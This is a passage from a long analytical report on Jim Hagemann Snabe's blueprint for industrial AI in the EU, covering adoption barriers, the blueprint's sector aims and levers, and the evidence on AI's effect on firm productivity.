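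Eurostat's survey asks about obstacles only if a firm has considered AI and doesn't use it. Across the EU, about 70% of that group lacked the relevant expertise. BCCI points out that the same answer comes to under 8% of all firms, which is why news reports give such different figures for one barrier. Destatis has published the German results for 2026, in which firms could give several reasons:

| Reason for not using AI | Share of German firms that had considered it |
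|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 65% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 61% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 60% |
| Incompatible equipment, software or systems | 47% |
| Trouble with availability or quality of data | 41% |
| Cost | 36% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 18% |

**Preparing data.** The toolmaker needs correctly labelled photographs of good and scratched parts, but it may scratch only a few dozen parts a year. It should also know which machine and batch each part came from. Larger manufacturers keep such records in planning software that tracks orders, stock and production. In Latvia, 96% of large firms have this software but only 33% of small ones do, according to the national statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde.

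AI can be hard to connect to old machines. The camera has to send a stop signal to a milling machine that may be twenty years old, with a controller that wasn't designed to receive one. Someone then has to fit extra electronics, or an operator has to press the button. Large firms have this trouble too. In 2024, 41% of large German firms that had considered AI cited incompatibility, compared with 44% of small ones, according to Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies*.

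**Checking legal duties.** A camera that films only metal raises few legal questions. If it also films the people at the machine, EU data protection law applies, and in Germany the works council, which represents the employees, has a say. If a failure could injure someone, the toolmaker also has to check machinery safety rules. A company like Siemens has its own lawyers for this, but the toolmaker may have to pay for legal advice even if it turns out to have hardly any duties.

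**Training staff.** The inspectors have to learn when to overrule the camera, and somebody has to retrain the model when the firm starts making a new part. Only 20% of the Romanian firms had any training measures. In Finland, where 55% of firms use AI, only 27% have written down any rules or practices for it, according to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026). Hiring is difficult too. About half of the Portuguese firms that tried to recruit IT specialists in 2025 had trouble filling the jobs, according to dnoticias.pt's *Número de empresas que usam inteligência artificial sobe para 19,6% em 2026* (2026).

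**Moving from pilot to routine.** A toolmaker's trial of an AI inspection system on one machine can succeed because a keen engineer looks after it. To extend the system to every machine, the firm has to pay for more cameras, put someone in charge and change how its inspectors work, before it knows how much it will save. In the Romanian survey, 11.8% of firms were testing pilots, 13.5% used AI regularly in some activities, and 3.3% had integrated it into their processes. In over half of the firms that used AI, it reached less than a quarter of employees (Tătaru, 2026, *6 din 10 firme din România folosesc AI*).

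Use is shallow in richer countries as well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* shows that 57% of American firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. These surveys are snapshots, so they can't show how many pilots failed and how many were just new, though many must be new because adoption is growing so fast.

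### Whether EU rules are the main obstacle

Lack of expertise is the top barrier to AI adoption in the EU as a whole, with legal uncertainty some way behind. The ECB economists also found that missing skills were the most common barrier, ahead of privacy, ethics and compatibility, Cyprus Mail reports. Companies often blame EU rules for slow adoption, and Snabe's blueprint recommends simpler ones, but these rankings give the complaint only limited support.

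In Germany, data protection and legal uncertainty are only four or five points behind lack of knowledge. Since firms could choose several answers, the share that named at least one of the two could easily exceed 65%. But not all of those worries are about regulation. A toolmaker may be afraid that its drawings will end up with a competitor if it uploads them to an American chatbot. And a firm that finds the law unclear might need a clear explanation of the rules more than it needs them loosened.

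Two comparisons in the survey also test the effect of EU law without relying on the reasons firms give. The same data protection law and AI Act apply in Denmark and Romania, so they can't explain why Danish firms were eight times as likely as Romanian ones to use AI. If the laws held firms back equally in every member state, American firms, which have neither law at home, should be well ahead in the share using AI, but they aren't.

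None of this shows that rules aren't an obstacle to the uses that matter most to Snabe. The adoption rate mostly reflects chatbots, and a chatbot that writes advertisements faces little regulation. Rules matter more for driverless vehicles and medical AI. If the law keeps a supplier from offering such a product in Europe, the firms that might have bought it won't report legal problems, because they never had a product to consider. The survey also doesn't cover hospitals, so it misses those that can't share their patients' records.

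## What the blueprint proposes

Snabe's blueprint contains ten initiatives. Six would apply AI in specific sectors: health, transport, advanced manufacturing, agri-food, defence and space, and robotics. The other four would strengthen the underlying technology: models, the software that governs them, compute and chips. Each initiative has an aim for 2030 and steps for the first 12 months. Snabe also proposes four measures to speed up all ten: shared industrial data, simpler rules, faster certification, and public money where private investors won't take the risk.

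### Status and timetable

The blueprint is not binding, and Adevărul reports that it carries a disclaimer that the views of Snabe and his team do not commit the Commission. The Commission is collecting comments through an online questionnaire until 22 January 2027 and will take stock in March. An "Industrial AI Action Forum" with companies and public bodies may take place that month, according to maxvalle.it's *Intelligenza artificiale industriale* (2026), an article by an Italian consultant to small firms. Any recommendation that needs a new law would usually take more than a year after that.

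It is unclear whether a fuller report will follow. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), which closely follows the Commission's announcement, describes the blueprint as the report due in March, delivered early. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa* says the full report is still due in March.

The Commission says the report was published four months early because AI is progressing so quickly. The EU's budget talks are another likely reason. National leaders meet on 17 December to negotiate the 2028–2034 budget, and some want a deal by the end of the year. Snabe asks for support from that budget, and a report published in March could have come too late to influence it.

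In his best-known warning, Snabe asks Europe to speed up and find its direction within 12 to 18 months. The headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) turns this into a deadline for closing the gap, which nobody could meet. Neither Adevărul nor TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* gives a calculation behind the figure, and nothing irreversible is known to happen in May 2028. According to ABC Color, Snabe expects the initiatives to make progress over the same period, so the figure looks more like a planning period than a forecast.

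### Aims for the six sectors

| Sector | What AI would do | Aim for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Help doctors prevent disease and fit treatment to the patient | Move the focus of care from treatment to prevention |
| Transport | Drive passengers and freight | 7% of Europeans use driverless vehicles |
| Advanced manufacturing | Design parts and run production | 80% of manufacturers more productive through AI and robotics |
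| Agri-food | Help run the farm and the supply chain | An AI "co-farmer" that can work across a whole farm |
| Defence and space | Support military operations and the space industry | Every member state's army "AI-native" |
| Robotics | Control machines in all the other sectors | Europe as the world's reference for physical AI |

The Commission had already begun part of the health initiative, a network of screening centres that use AI. It set itself a deadline of the second quarter of 2027 to establish the network, and nearly 350 health organisations have joined, Teleborsa reports. When von der Leyen received the blueprint, she said that early diagnosis can cut deaths from breast cancer by 30–40%. That figure applies to early diagnosis by any means, and most EU countries already screen for breast cancer, so AI should get credit only for what it adds. It does seem to add something. In MASAI,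 a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Prevention in the wider sense is further away, because developers need the records of millions of patients over many years to predict who will fall ill. An EU law, the European Health Data Space, covers the reuse of such records for research and development, but most of those provisions apply only from March 2029. That leaves developers less than two years to build, test and certify tools based on these records before the end of 2030.

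Nobody can judge whether an army is "AI-native" until the term is defined. National governments also command and pay for their armies, so the Commission can do little more than co-finance joint projects. In robotics, von der Leyen said Europe must develop, train and build advanced robots as well as use them. This is an expensive development goal, whereas the plan began as advice to concentrate on using AI.

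### Manufacturing

Manufacturing employs more than 30 million people in the EU, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*. Snabe's aims for 2030 are that AI and robotics make 80% of manufacturers more productive, and that the gap between the adoption rates of large and small firms falls from 38 percentage points to under 15. For the first year, he proposes a first industrial model and a kit for 1,000 SMEs. Innovation Post's *Industrial AI, il piano dell’UE per rilanciare la competitività* reports that he also proposes vouchers to support investment by SMEs, and models trained on European industrial data.

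The EU already had a similar-sounding target. The Brussels Times' *EU mobilises €1 billion to catch up on AI* gives it as 75% of businesses using AI by 2030. But under the 2022 law that set the target, the EU's Digital Decade programme, firms also count if they use cloud computing or big data, so many firms that have never used AI meet it. If the target covered AI alone, and the adoption rate really is about 30% in 2026, the rate would have to rise by about 11 points a year, only slightly faster than it seems to be rising now.

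Snabe's 80% is much harder to reach, because the firms must also have become more productive as a result of AI or robots. It is also harder to measure. If a foundry installs an inspection system and its output per worker rises by 4% in the same year, some of the increase may come from fuller order books, a new furnace or the retirement of its slowest shift. A statistician would need to compare it with similar foundries that don't have the system, and few of those will be left by 2030 if the plan works. In practice, officials will probably ask firms whether AI has made them more productive, and firms that have just paid for a system tend to say yes.

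The gap between large and small firms is at least clearly defined. If 95% of large firms use AI in 2030, meeting the target will require more than 80% of small firms to use it, nearly five times the share that did in 2025. The gap has been widening, but that alone doesn't make the target hopeless. When large firms adopt first, the gap widens until most of them have adopted, then narrows as small firms follow.

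Small firms could close the gap in the official statistics by buying cheap chatbot licences, without changing anything in their factories. ABC Color reports that Snabe also wants European industrial models, and AI agents that design products and run production, to become standard among large engineering companies, with support for SMEs. If large companies adopt these tools first, the gap in industrial AI will widen while the official gap shrinks.

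The kit is the step aimed most directly at firms like the toolmaker that wants a camera to find scratched parts. Standard software can supply some of what the toolmaker needs, but most of the work, such as connecting the camera to an old machine, is specific to each plant. A kit would therefore have to include visits from people who can do that work, which cost far more than a download. The EU has roughly two million manufacturing firms, most of them tiny, so 1,000 firms is about one in 2,000. That is plenty for a trial, provided that someone measures the results and compares them with those of firms that didn't get the kit, but too few to have much effect on the 80% target.

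Developers could train the first industrial model from scratch, which might cost hundreds of millions of euros, or adapt an existing open-weight model for a small fraction of that. Adapting one fits Snabe's argument better.

### The farm assistant and the driverless lorry

Snabe wants his "co-farmer" to operate across the whole farm, whereas the "copilot" in the Commission expert's slides would only advise farmers. A copilot might detect from satellite images and soil sensors that one corner of a field is dry and suggest watering it. A co-farmer could also start the pump, postpone spraying because rain is coming, and order less fertiliser for next month. It would need access to equipment from several manufacturers, and the farmer would need to know who pays if it ruins a crop.

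Snabe wants sufficient support for it in the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's farm subsidies, for 2028–2034. The Commission proposed cutting that budget from €387 billion to about €300 billion. On 21 November, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of national leaders, presented a revised plan that would cut the EU budget as a whole to about 10% below the Commission's proposal but reserve more of it for farming. The agricultural economist Alan Matthews puts the guaranteed total under this plan at about €343 billion, 11% less than today before adjusting for inflation. The agriculture commissioner, Christophe Hansen, told Agence France-Presse on 1 December that everything was still open to negotiation.

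Money for the co-farmer would compete with payments that farmers already rely on. Costa's plan provides for average income support of €90 to €240 per hectare. At those rates, a 50-hectare farm would get roughly €4,500 to €12,000 a year, and a €3,000 subscription would take between a quarter and two-thirds of it. Almost two-thirds of the 9.1 million farms Eurostat counted in the EU in 2020 were under 5 hectares. The co-farmer makes most sense for big arable and dairy farms, which are also the most likely to buy it without help.

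The obstacle for driverless vehicles is mostly legal. Since 2022 the EU has had common rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which at first covered only up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. But manufacturers must test prototypes on public roads before they can apply for approval, and national authorities issue the test permits. National law also determines who counts as the driver and where the vehicle may go. A Swedish company that wants to test a driverless lorry between Gothenburg and Hamburg must deal with Sweden, Denmark and Germany, each of which may ask for different evidence.

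According to Mediafax, Snabe wants faster test permits and harmonised rules on autonomous vehicles across the 27 countries, with action in the coming year. Under common rules, the company could present one set of test results everywhere. A full EU law won't be in force within a year, but governments could agree much sooner to accept each other's permits. They may refuse for bad reasons or for good ones, such as a lack of evidence that a vehicle that drives safely in Seville can handle ice in Finland.

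With common rules in place, 7% is possible but ambitious. It amounts to a little over 30 million people in the EU, where there are almost no commercial driverless services yet. A lot depends on what "use" means, because 30 million people each taking one robotaxi ride from an airport would be a much smaller achievement than 30 million regular passengers.

### How a data pool would work

The first lever is shared data. Snabe wants industries to propose the data pools, under standard contracts that would also protect trade secrets. Companies now negotiate such contracts from scratch, and small firms can't afford the lawyers.

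Imagine 100 workshops that use similar milling machines. The bearings in a machine's spindle, the part that holds and turns the cutting tool, sometimes fail with little warning and stop production for days. Each workshop has such a failure about once every two years, but together they have about 50 a year, enough to start training a model. A pool could run like this:

1. The members sign a contract that allows one use of the data, predicting spindle failures.
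2. The workshops contribute vibration and temperature readings, with notes on each repair. The machine makers explain what the sensors measure. Everyone removes customers' names and the designs of parts.
3. A neutral operator, whom no member controls, puts the data into a common format and checks it.
4. A software developer trains the model on 80 workshops and tests it on the other 20, to see whether it works on machines it hasn't encountered.
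5. The members use the model, and outsiders pay for a licence.

The hardest clause to write is the one that sets out who owns the model. A developer that owns the model has a good reason to keep improving it, but the workshops may end up paying rising prices for a product made from their own records. Joint ownership by the members avoids this, but 100 owners then have to agree on every sale and every expensive update. A third solution is to give each member a permanent copy that it can adapt, while the developer keeps the right to sell the model to others. This would suit most workshops, although their copies would soon go out of date if nobody maintained them.

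A workshop might still refuse to join the pool, because running hours reveal how busy it is and cutting speeds may reveal how it makes a difficult part so cheaply. If it joins and later leaves, it can stop sending readings, but the developer can't easily remove what the model has learned from the old ones. Secrecy is easier to protect with federated learning, in which each workshop trains the model on its own premises and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. However, this doesn't settle the question of ownership, and an expert can sometimes reconstruct part of the data from the changes.

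Large firms have a different reason to stay out. A manufacturer with 80 of these machines has 40 failures a year if they break down at the same rate, so it can train a decent model alone. By joining, it would improve its own model a little and give its smaller competitors one that they couldn't have built themselves. The firms whose data would help the pool most are therefore the hardest to attract. The pool could pay members according to what they contribute, but then someone must decide what a vibration record is worth. Competition authorities may also object if rivals can work out each other's output from the shared data. Pools are easier to set up among members that don't compete, such as hospitals in different regions, or factories in different industries that use the same pumps.

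Standard contracts would make joining cheaper but wouldn't give the large manufacturer more reason to join. Industry has also been working on data-sharing systems for years. The European Files names Manufacturing-X, an initiative for exchanging data between industrial firms, as one of the European schemes shaping them. Snabe mainly adds an emphasis on training models together and deciding in advance who gets them.

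According to Adevărul, he also recommends letting manufacturers use data to train AI that improves their products. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the maker of a connected machine can use the non-personal data it generates only if the contract with the customer allows it. A looser rule could lead to better machines, but it would also shift bargaining power from customers to manufacturers, including Siemens, whose supervisory board Snabe chairs.

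### Simpler rules

Snabe wants the EU to clarify how its laws apply to industrial AI, and to reduce complexity where it can without giving up protection of rights and safety. This is the least specific of the four levers. As maxvalle.it points out, the blueprint's summary doesn't discuss the existing laws.

The AI Act sets duties according to risk. A system that recommends films has almost none. A system classed as high-risk needs, among other things, a process for managing its risks, suitable training data, records of its operation, technical documentation and human oversight. Systems fall into this class in two main ways. Some are used in a sensitive area that the law lists, such as recruitment or credit. Others perform a safety function in a product that already has its own safety law and needs an independent check.

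Industry objected most to how the AI Act treats products. A press that uses AI to stop the ram when a hand comes too close would have had to satisfy both the machinery rules and the AI Act, with a separate set of documents for each. ZVEI, Germany's electrical and digital industry association, complains of such overlaps with machinery and medical device law in its essay *Industrial AI as the bridge to Europe’s digital future*.

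The EU had already dealt with much of this before Snabe's appointment. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators for the Parliament and the governments reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The deal moved most AI in factory machinery to the machinery rules. Tech Jack Solutions reports that it also postponed the main high-risk deadlines into 2027 and 2028. The duties for sensitive areas had been due to start in August 2026, and those for products in August 2027.

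A postponement helps a firm that isn't ready, but the rules are just as complicated when they take effect. It can also add to the uncertainty, because a firm that has seen one deadline move may wait for the next to move too. Clear guidance would help the toolmaker more than another delay, but the Commission has been slow to provide it. The AI Act required guidelines on what counts as high-risk by February 2026, yet companies in the listed areas still had until 23 June to comment. Guidelines also don't bind the courts, and 27 national authorities may interpret them differently.

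Key4biz reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, welcomed the blueprint by promising to simplify the rules further. Simplifying them would probably help makers of medical AI and driverless vehicles more than the many firms that have never considered AI.

### Faster certification

According to Adevărul, Snabe complains that procedures move more slowly than the technology. A certificate confirms that a product met certain requirements at the time of testing. This works well for a lift, which stays much the same for thirty years. But a supplier of software that reads mammograms may want to improve it every few months, while certifying a medical device in the EU often takes more than a year. The supplier can then either sell an old, certified version or wait for a better one to be certified.

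He proposes two remedies. Authorities, standards bodies and industry would agree on common testing methods, so that suppliers know beforehand what they have to show. Suppliers could also reuse evidence. If a model's developer has shown that it handles blurred images, the 30 companies that build products on it wouldn't each have to show this again, and could test only what they had added. According to maxvalle.it, Snabe also wants certificates showing how open a model is and whether buyers can verify its controls, which would help firms without specialists choose between suppliers.

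Reusing evidence can go wrong when conditions differ. A model that reliably finds tumours in images from one make of scanner may do worse with another, or with women who have denser breast tissue than the patients in the original test. An assessor therefore has to judge which old evidence still applies, which requires experts who are already in short supply. A mistake in that judgement affects all 30 products.

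The AI Act already lets suppliers make some updates without a new assessment, if they describe in advance which changes they plan to make and how they will check them, and the assessor accepts the plan. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar scheme for medical devices. Extending this approach to more products would probably save more time than a new certificate would, because the delay comes mostly from repeated assessments of the same product.

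### Public money

The fourth lever is financing. Snabe expects most of the money to come from the private sector. He would use public money only where the risk is too high for a single company, the return is far off, or Europe as a whole gains something no investor can sell, such as secure computing for defence. He lists grants, guarantees and investment alongside private funds as the tools. maxvalle.it notes that no sums or calls for applications accompany them, and advises small firms not to postpone projects in the hope of subsidies that don't exist yet.

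The principle is sound, but officials find it hard to apply. They need to pick projects that are good enough to succeed but that nobody would otherwise pay for, and applicants know much better than officials whether their projects fit that description. A company that would have bought the robot anyway has a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk.

Vouchers for SMEs are one of the few parts of the plan with experimental evidence. In 2004 the Dutch government held a lottery for €7,500 vouchers that SMEs could spend on research by public institutes. *Do Innovation Vouchers Help SMEs to Cross the Bridge towards Science?* (2006), by Maarten Cornet, Björn Vroomen and Marc van der Steeg, compared the winners with the losers. It found that of every ten vouchers, eight led to a project that would not have happened otherwise, one paid for a project that the firm would have commissioned anyway, and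 one went unused.

Those results are excellent, but they measure projects started, not whether the firms became more productive. Hasan Bakhshi and colleagues followed firms for longer in *Creative Credits* (2013), an experiment in Manchester with £4,000 vouchers for design, video and other creative services. Six months after their projects, firms that won vouchers had introduced more innovations than unsuccessful applicants, and their sales had grown faster. After a year the difference had disappeared. The benefits of an AI voucher could well fade too if it pays for a pilot but nobody pays for the changes needed to make the pilot part of the firm's routine. Since lack of knowledge stops more German firms than cost does, vouchers should at least cover advice and training as well as equipment.

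### What is new since the Apply AI Strategy

Much of the blueprint resembles the Apply AI Strategy of 8 October 2025, which, unlike the blueprint, is official Commission policy. The strategy has projects for particular sectors and an "AI first" policy, which asks companies and public bodies to consider AI whenever they face an important decision or a problem. It covers more of the economy than Snabe does, including energy, construction and culture. The network of screening centres comes from the strategy, as does the idea of supporting AI models and agents made for manufacturing, which the Commission announced in *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake in European industry* (2025).

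The European Commission also put about €1 billion from existing programmes into the strategy. By 2026 the strategy had led to dozens of funding calls worth up to that amount, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. Even if all the money had gone to manufacturing, it would have come to about €33 per worker in that sector.

Snabe's main additions are the numerical aims for 2030, the standard contracts for data pools and the reuse of evidence in certification. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, trade unions and other groups, had asked in its opinion on the *Apply AI Strategy* for measurable indicators with regular public reporting. It also wanted predictable long-term funding from the 2028–2034 budget, with separate instruments for SMEs. The blueprint partly meets the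 first request, but Snabe can't provide the funding because the governments and the Parliament decide on the budget.

### Which proposals have money or law behind them

The screening centres are the most secure of the sector initiatives, with a Commission deadline and hundreds of participants. Makers of industrial machinery have the May deal on the AI Act. The co-farmer, the AI-native armies and the 7% aim for driverless vehicles depend on decisions that national governments have yet to make. Companies could start data pools immediately if they wanted them, since no new law is needed. The industrial model, the SME kit and the vouchers have no budget of their own.

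Money for them could come from the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed for the next long-term budget. Von der Leyen stressed the fund's importance when she received the blueprint, but it is part of the same negotiations as the farm subsidies, and Germany and the Netherlands want further cuts. A week earlier, the Commission had also proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund in a law on quantum technology. An equity fund buys shares in companies, so it suits a robotics start-up that needs capital to grow, but not a toolmaker that needs help with a camera.

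These funds would be small compared with what von der Leyen thinks Europe needs. According to TRT Haber, she told reporters that the Commission had put the necessary investment at about €500 billion, and that most of it must come from private investors. The €1 billion for Apply AI is 0.2% of that. The €500 billion figure covers everything from rare earths and energy to chips and AI applications, so it isn't the price of the blueprint.

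Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital companies, welcomed the blueprint on the day it came out and called for concrete implementation. Its members sell the software and services that a faster roll-out would require. The firms that would have to buy them have more reason for doubt. maxvalle.it interprets the plan as written mainly for large companies, because the summary mentions SMEs only once, in connection with manufacturing. The plan does offer SMEs the vouchers and the kit, and SME associations have until 22 January to ask for more.

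The European Parliament will have a say when the Commission proposes laws based on the blueprint and when the long-term budget needs Parliament's consent, but it doesn't vote on the blueprint itself. Snabe's appointment ends on 31 March 2027, so unless the Commission extends it, someone else will have to defend his proposals in Parliament.

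## How AI changes a firm's productivity

Snabe's aim for 2030 assumes that adopting AI makes manufacturers more productive. This is probably true on average. The best European estimate is that output per worker rises by about 4%, but firms with fewer than 50 employees show no measurable gain. In American factories, industrial AI lowered productivity at first. In a recent four-country survey, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity.

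### How AI raises output per worker

The simplest gain is speed. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which customer-support workers got 14% more done and people finished writing tasks in 40% less time. The gain for a whole firm is much smaller, because most of its working hours go on other things. At the toolmaker that inspects its milled parts by eye, three of the 60 employees might spend all their time writing quotations and answering customers. That is 5% of the firm's working hours, so saving 40% of those hours frees up 2%. Output rises only if the three do something useful with the time they save. If the milling machines are already running at full capacity, faster quotations won't produce more parts.

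AI can also prevent defects and stoppages. A camera that spots a scratch straight after milling saves the toolmaker from polishing and packing a part that it will have to scrap. Predictive maintenance software models a machine's normal vibration and temperature and warns staff when the readings drift, so they can replace a bearing on Saturday instead of losing Tuesday's production. When Sachsenmilch, a German dairy, tried this with Siemens software, its staff and Siemens first had to analyse how particular machines fail and fit new vibration sensors, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *AI-supported predictive maintenance* (2025). A plant that loses 8% of its hours to breakdowns can gain far more than one that loses 1%.

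In design, firms save by testing ideas on a computer before building them. An engineer who used to build and test four prototypes of a bracket can have AI software score thousands of versions, then build only the best two. Much of the benefit comes later, when the finished part uses less metal or takes less time to mill, so accountants would rarely attribute it to AI.

A firm can charge more for a new product that its rivals don't sell, which raises output per worker even if no one works faster. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives in the United States in late 2025. Productivity gains from AI were most clearly associated with better products and with reaching or serving customers better. The gains had no robust link with cutting labour costs, although this mattered somewhat more at large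 firms. In Europe, Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms using AI were 5.5 percentage points more likely than comparable firms to develop something new to the world market, though inventive firms may simply be more inclined to adopt AI.

Reorganising work probably brings the largest gains and takes the longest. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came decades later, once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The toolmaker could similarly use the camera to check every part and have the inspectors trace scratches to the machine that causes them.

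### The Pringles factory in Kutno

Bloomberg Law's *AI for Industry Is Europe’s Hope to Salvage Manufacturing Edge* (2026) opens with a factory in Kutno, Poland, where Kellanova makes Pringles. Potatoes and flour vary between deliveries, and a small difference in starch changes how much water the dough absorbs and whether it sticks to the rollers. Doughmakers used to stretch a piece of dough or look at the fried crisps, then adjust the water, the oil or the machines, usually after something had gone wrong.

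Now sensors, lasers and cameras measure the temperature, humidity and protein content of the dough, among other things. A machine-learning model uses the readings to run a digital twin, a simulation that predicts how the dough will behave later on the production line. If the model predicts a problem, it recommends a change to the recipe, such as a little more water. Bloomberg Law describes the software as adjusting the recipe itself, but according to *Bigger crunch, smaller footprint* (2026), a brochure from Siemens, which supplied the software, the operator makes the final decision. Product developers also use the twin to test new recipes and ingredients before trying them on the real line.

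Siemens says the line's capacity rose by 10%, while waste fell by 13% and energy use by 7%. BakeryandSnacks' *Can AI unlock your factory's hidden capacity?* (2026) reports that the project took four years, cost $4–5 million and had a return of more than 40%. If that is a yearly return, the system earns at least $1.6–2 million a year.

The mechanism is convincing, and gains of this size are plausible. But the figures come from the companies involved, and BakeryandSnacks points out that neither has published the line's output or reject rate from before the project. Nobody ran a similar line without the software for comparison. A good plant manager would probably have found some improvements over four years anyway, and Siemens attributes part of the 10% to faster filling and packaging. The companies also haven't disclosed what it costs to maintain the models and train the staff.

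A 10% rise in capacity isn't the same as a 10% rise in productivity, because capacity is the most a production line can make. If Kellanova sells no more crisps than before, output per worker rises only if the plant makes them in fewer working hours.

Case reports are also a biased sample, because Siemens has good reason to publish a brochure about Kutno but not about a dough project that failed. The Kutno brochure also appears to have been poorly checked, since it puts the factory's production at more than 100 million tons of crisps a year, over a quarter of the weight of the world's potato harvest. Bloomberg Law reports 100 million cans, which is surely right. The system runs on a single line in a plant that was already highly automated. Kellanova expects to extend it to Belgium and, in 2027, to the United States, and those factories will be a better test.

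### The European Investment Bank's study

Economists need data on many firms, including those that AI did not affect, to measure what it does for an ordinary firm. Aldasoro and colleagues, who work at the European Investment Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, combined company accounts with answers from 2019 to 2024 to the investment bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 American ones. They defined AI users broadly, as firms that used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of their business.

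AI users had about 16% more turnover per employee than other firms of the same size and age in the same country and sector. Most of this gap comes from other differences between the firms. Profitable firms with plenty of capital are more productive and can also afford more technology. Allowing for such differences reduced the gap to 2.8%.

That still leaves differences that don't appear in a firm's accounts, such as a talented manager. To get around this, the economists ignored whether each European firm actually used AI and looked at similar American firms:

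1. For each European firm, they found the five most similar American firms of the same sector and size class. They judged similarity by investment per employee, whether the firm had issued shares or bonds, whether it innovated, and whether it had a formal system for monitoring its performance.
2. If at least three of the five used AI, they treated the European firm as an AI user.
3. They then compared the productivity of the firms they had labelled as users with that of the others.

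An American food company's decision to use AI can't depend on a Polish manager's talent or on Polish subsidies, so the labels should not reflect either. This method gives a productivity gain of 4.1%, with a margin of error from about 0.4% to 8%. The gain is 3.4% when productivity is measured as value added per employee, which is a better measure because it excludes the materials a firm buys.

Some of the 4% may be the effect of good management rather than AI. The method matches a European firm that has a formal monitoring system with American firms that have one too, and those firms use more AI. But good monitoring probably raises productivity by itself, and the final comparison does not adjust for it or for whether the firm innovates. The 4% remains the best estimate for Europe, but the economists often call it "causal", which is too strong.

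They found no significant effect on employment, and average pay was about 3% higher in AI-using firms. They conclude that AI raises productivity by capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment or software, but they infer this mainly from the absence of job losses. Baslandze and colleagues looked at capital directly in American firms and found that it explained little of the productivity gain, because most firms rent AI by subscription.

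Large firms gained about 8% in productivity and medium-sized firms about 4%, although the second figure is only just distinguishable from zero. The estimates for firms with fewer than 50 employees are negative but very imprecise, so small firms might still be gaining as much as the average. The toolmaker, with 60 employees, is just large enough to count as medium-sized. Large firms can spread the cost of connecting AI to their machines over more output, and they are more likely to have the necessary data and specialists.

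Among firms using AI, those that spent more on training or on software and data gained more from it, while extra spending on machinery or research made no measurable difference. Spending an extra 1% of the firm's assets on software and data was associated with a productivity gain from AI about 2.4 percentage points higher, and spending the same amount on training with a gain 5.9 points higher. For a firm with €10 million in assets, that is an extra €100,000 a year on training. Few firms spend anything like that, so the 5.9-point figure is best not taken literally. Firms that train their staff may also be better run in other ways. Still, the result supports including training in Snabe's vouchers.

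### Why productivity can fall first

In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips after a firm adopts a major new technology and later rises above its old level. Part of the dip is an accounting effect. If three of the toolmaker's 60 employees stop making parts for a year to photograph and label scratched ones and train their colleagues, output falls by 5% with the same number of employees, so measured productivity also falls by 5%. The firm has made something valuable, but statisticians generally treat the work as a running cost, not an investment. Later, when the camera starts saving money, they count the extra output but not the capital that helped produce it, so they overstate the rise in productivity just as they overstated the fall.

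The dip can also be real, as McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) think it mostly was in American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, they worked with the US Census Bureau on a 2021 survey of factories and followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. They studied industrial AI from before chatbots, such as machine vision, maintenance software and AI-enabled robots. After adopting it, factories built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests they were struggling to adapt their production to it.

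The estimated loss depends on the method. In the 2021 survey, a plant that used one standard deviation more AI than another (roughly the typical difference between plants) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. When the economists compared the same firms before and after adoption, the loss was about 2%. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), by the same team, found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, so the loss is unlikely to be due to struggling factories turning to AI more often.

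McElheran and colleagues also made a third estimate, a 44% loss in productivity, based on whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. It applies only to plants that adopted AI but wouldn't have done so without the expertise, about 3% of the sample, and they warn against treating it as typical. Even for those plants, the estimate is hard to believe. A manager who complains about lacking AI expertise has probably looked into AI seriously, and may run a better factory than one who has never thought about it. In that case, the estimate would include a difference in productivity that AI didn't cause.

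Among firms that survived to 2021, those using AI in 2017 grew faster over the four years. At younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity. Across firms of all ages, the same difference was associated with 0.8% employment growth, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. If the two productivity measures are comparable, the younger plants had roughly made up their losses by 2021 but gained little beyond that. The calculation also leaves out firms that closed in the meantime, so it overstates the recovery.

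This study can't show how long the dip lasts, because the surveys didn't record the year each plant adopted AI. Losses appeared within a five-year period and faster growth in the four years after it, so a firm should probably plan for a dip lasting years rather than months.

Most of the losses fell on older plants, which McElheran and colleagues define as at least 25 years old. That is a worry for Europe, where many factories are older than that. When they brought in AI, many of these American plants abandoned good habits such as reviewing production figures with shop-floor workers and making sure that everyone knew the targets. The economists estimate that this explains about half of the older plants' losses. If so, a factory can avoid much of the damage at little cost by keeping up these habits.

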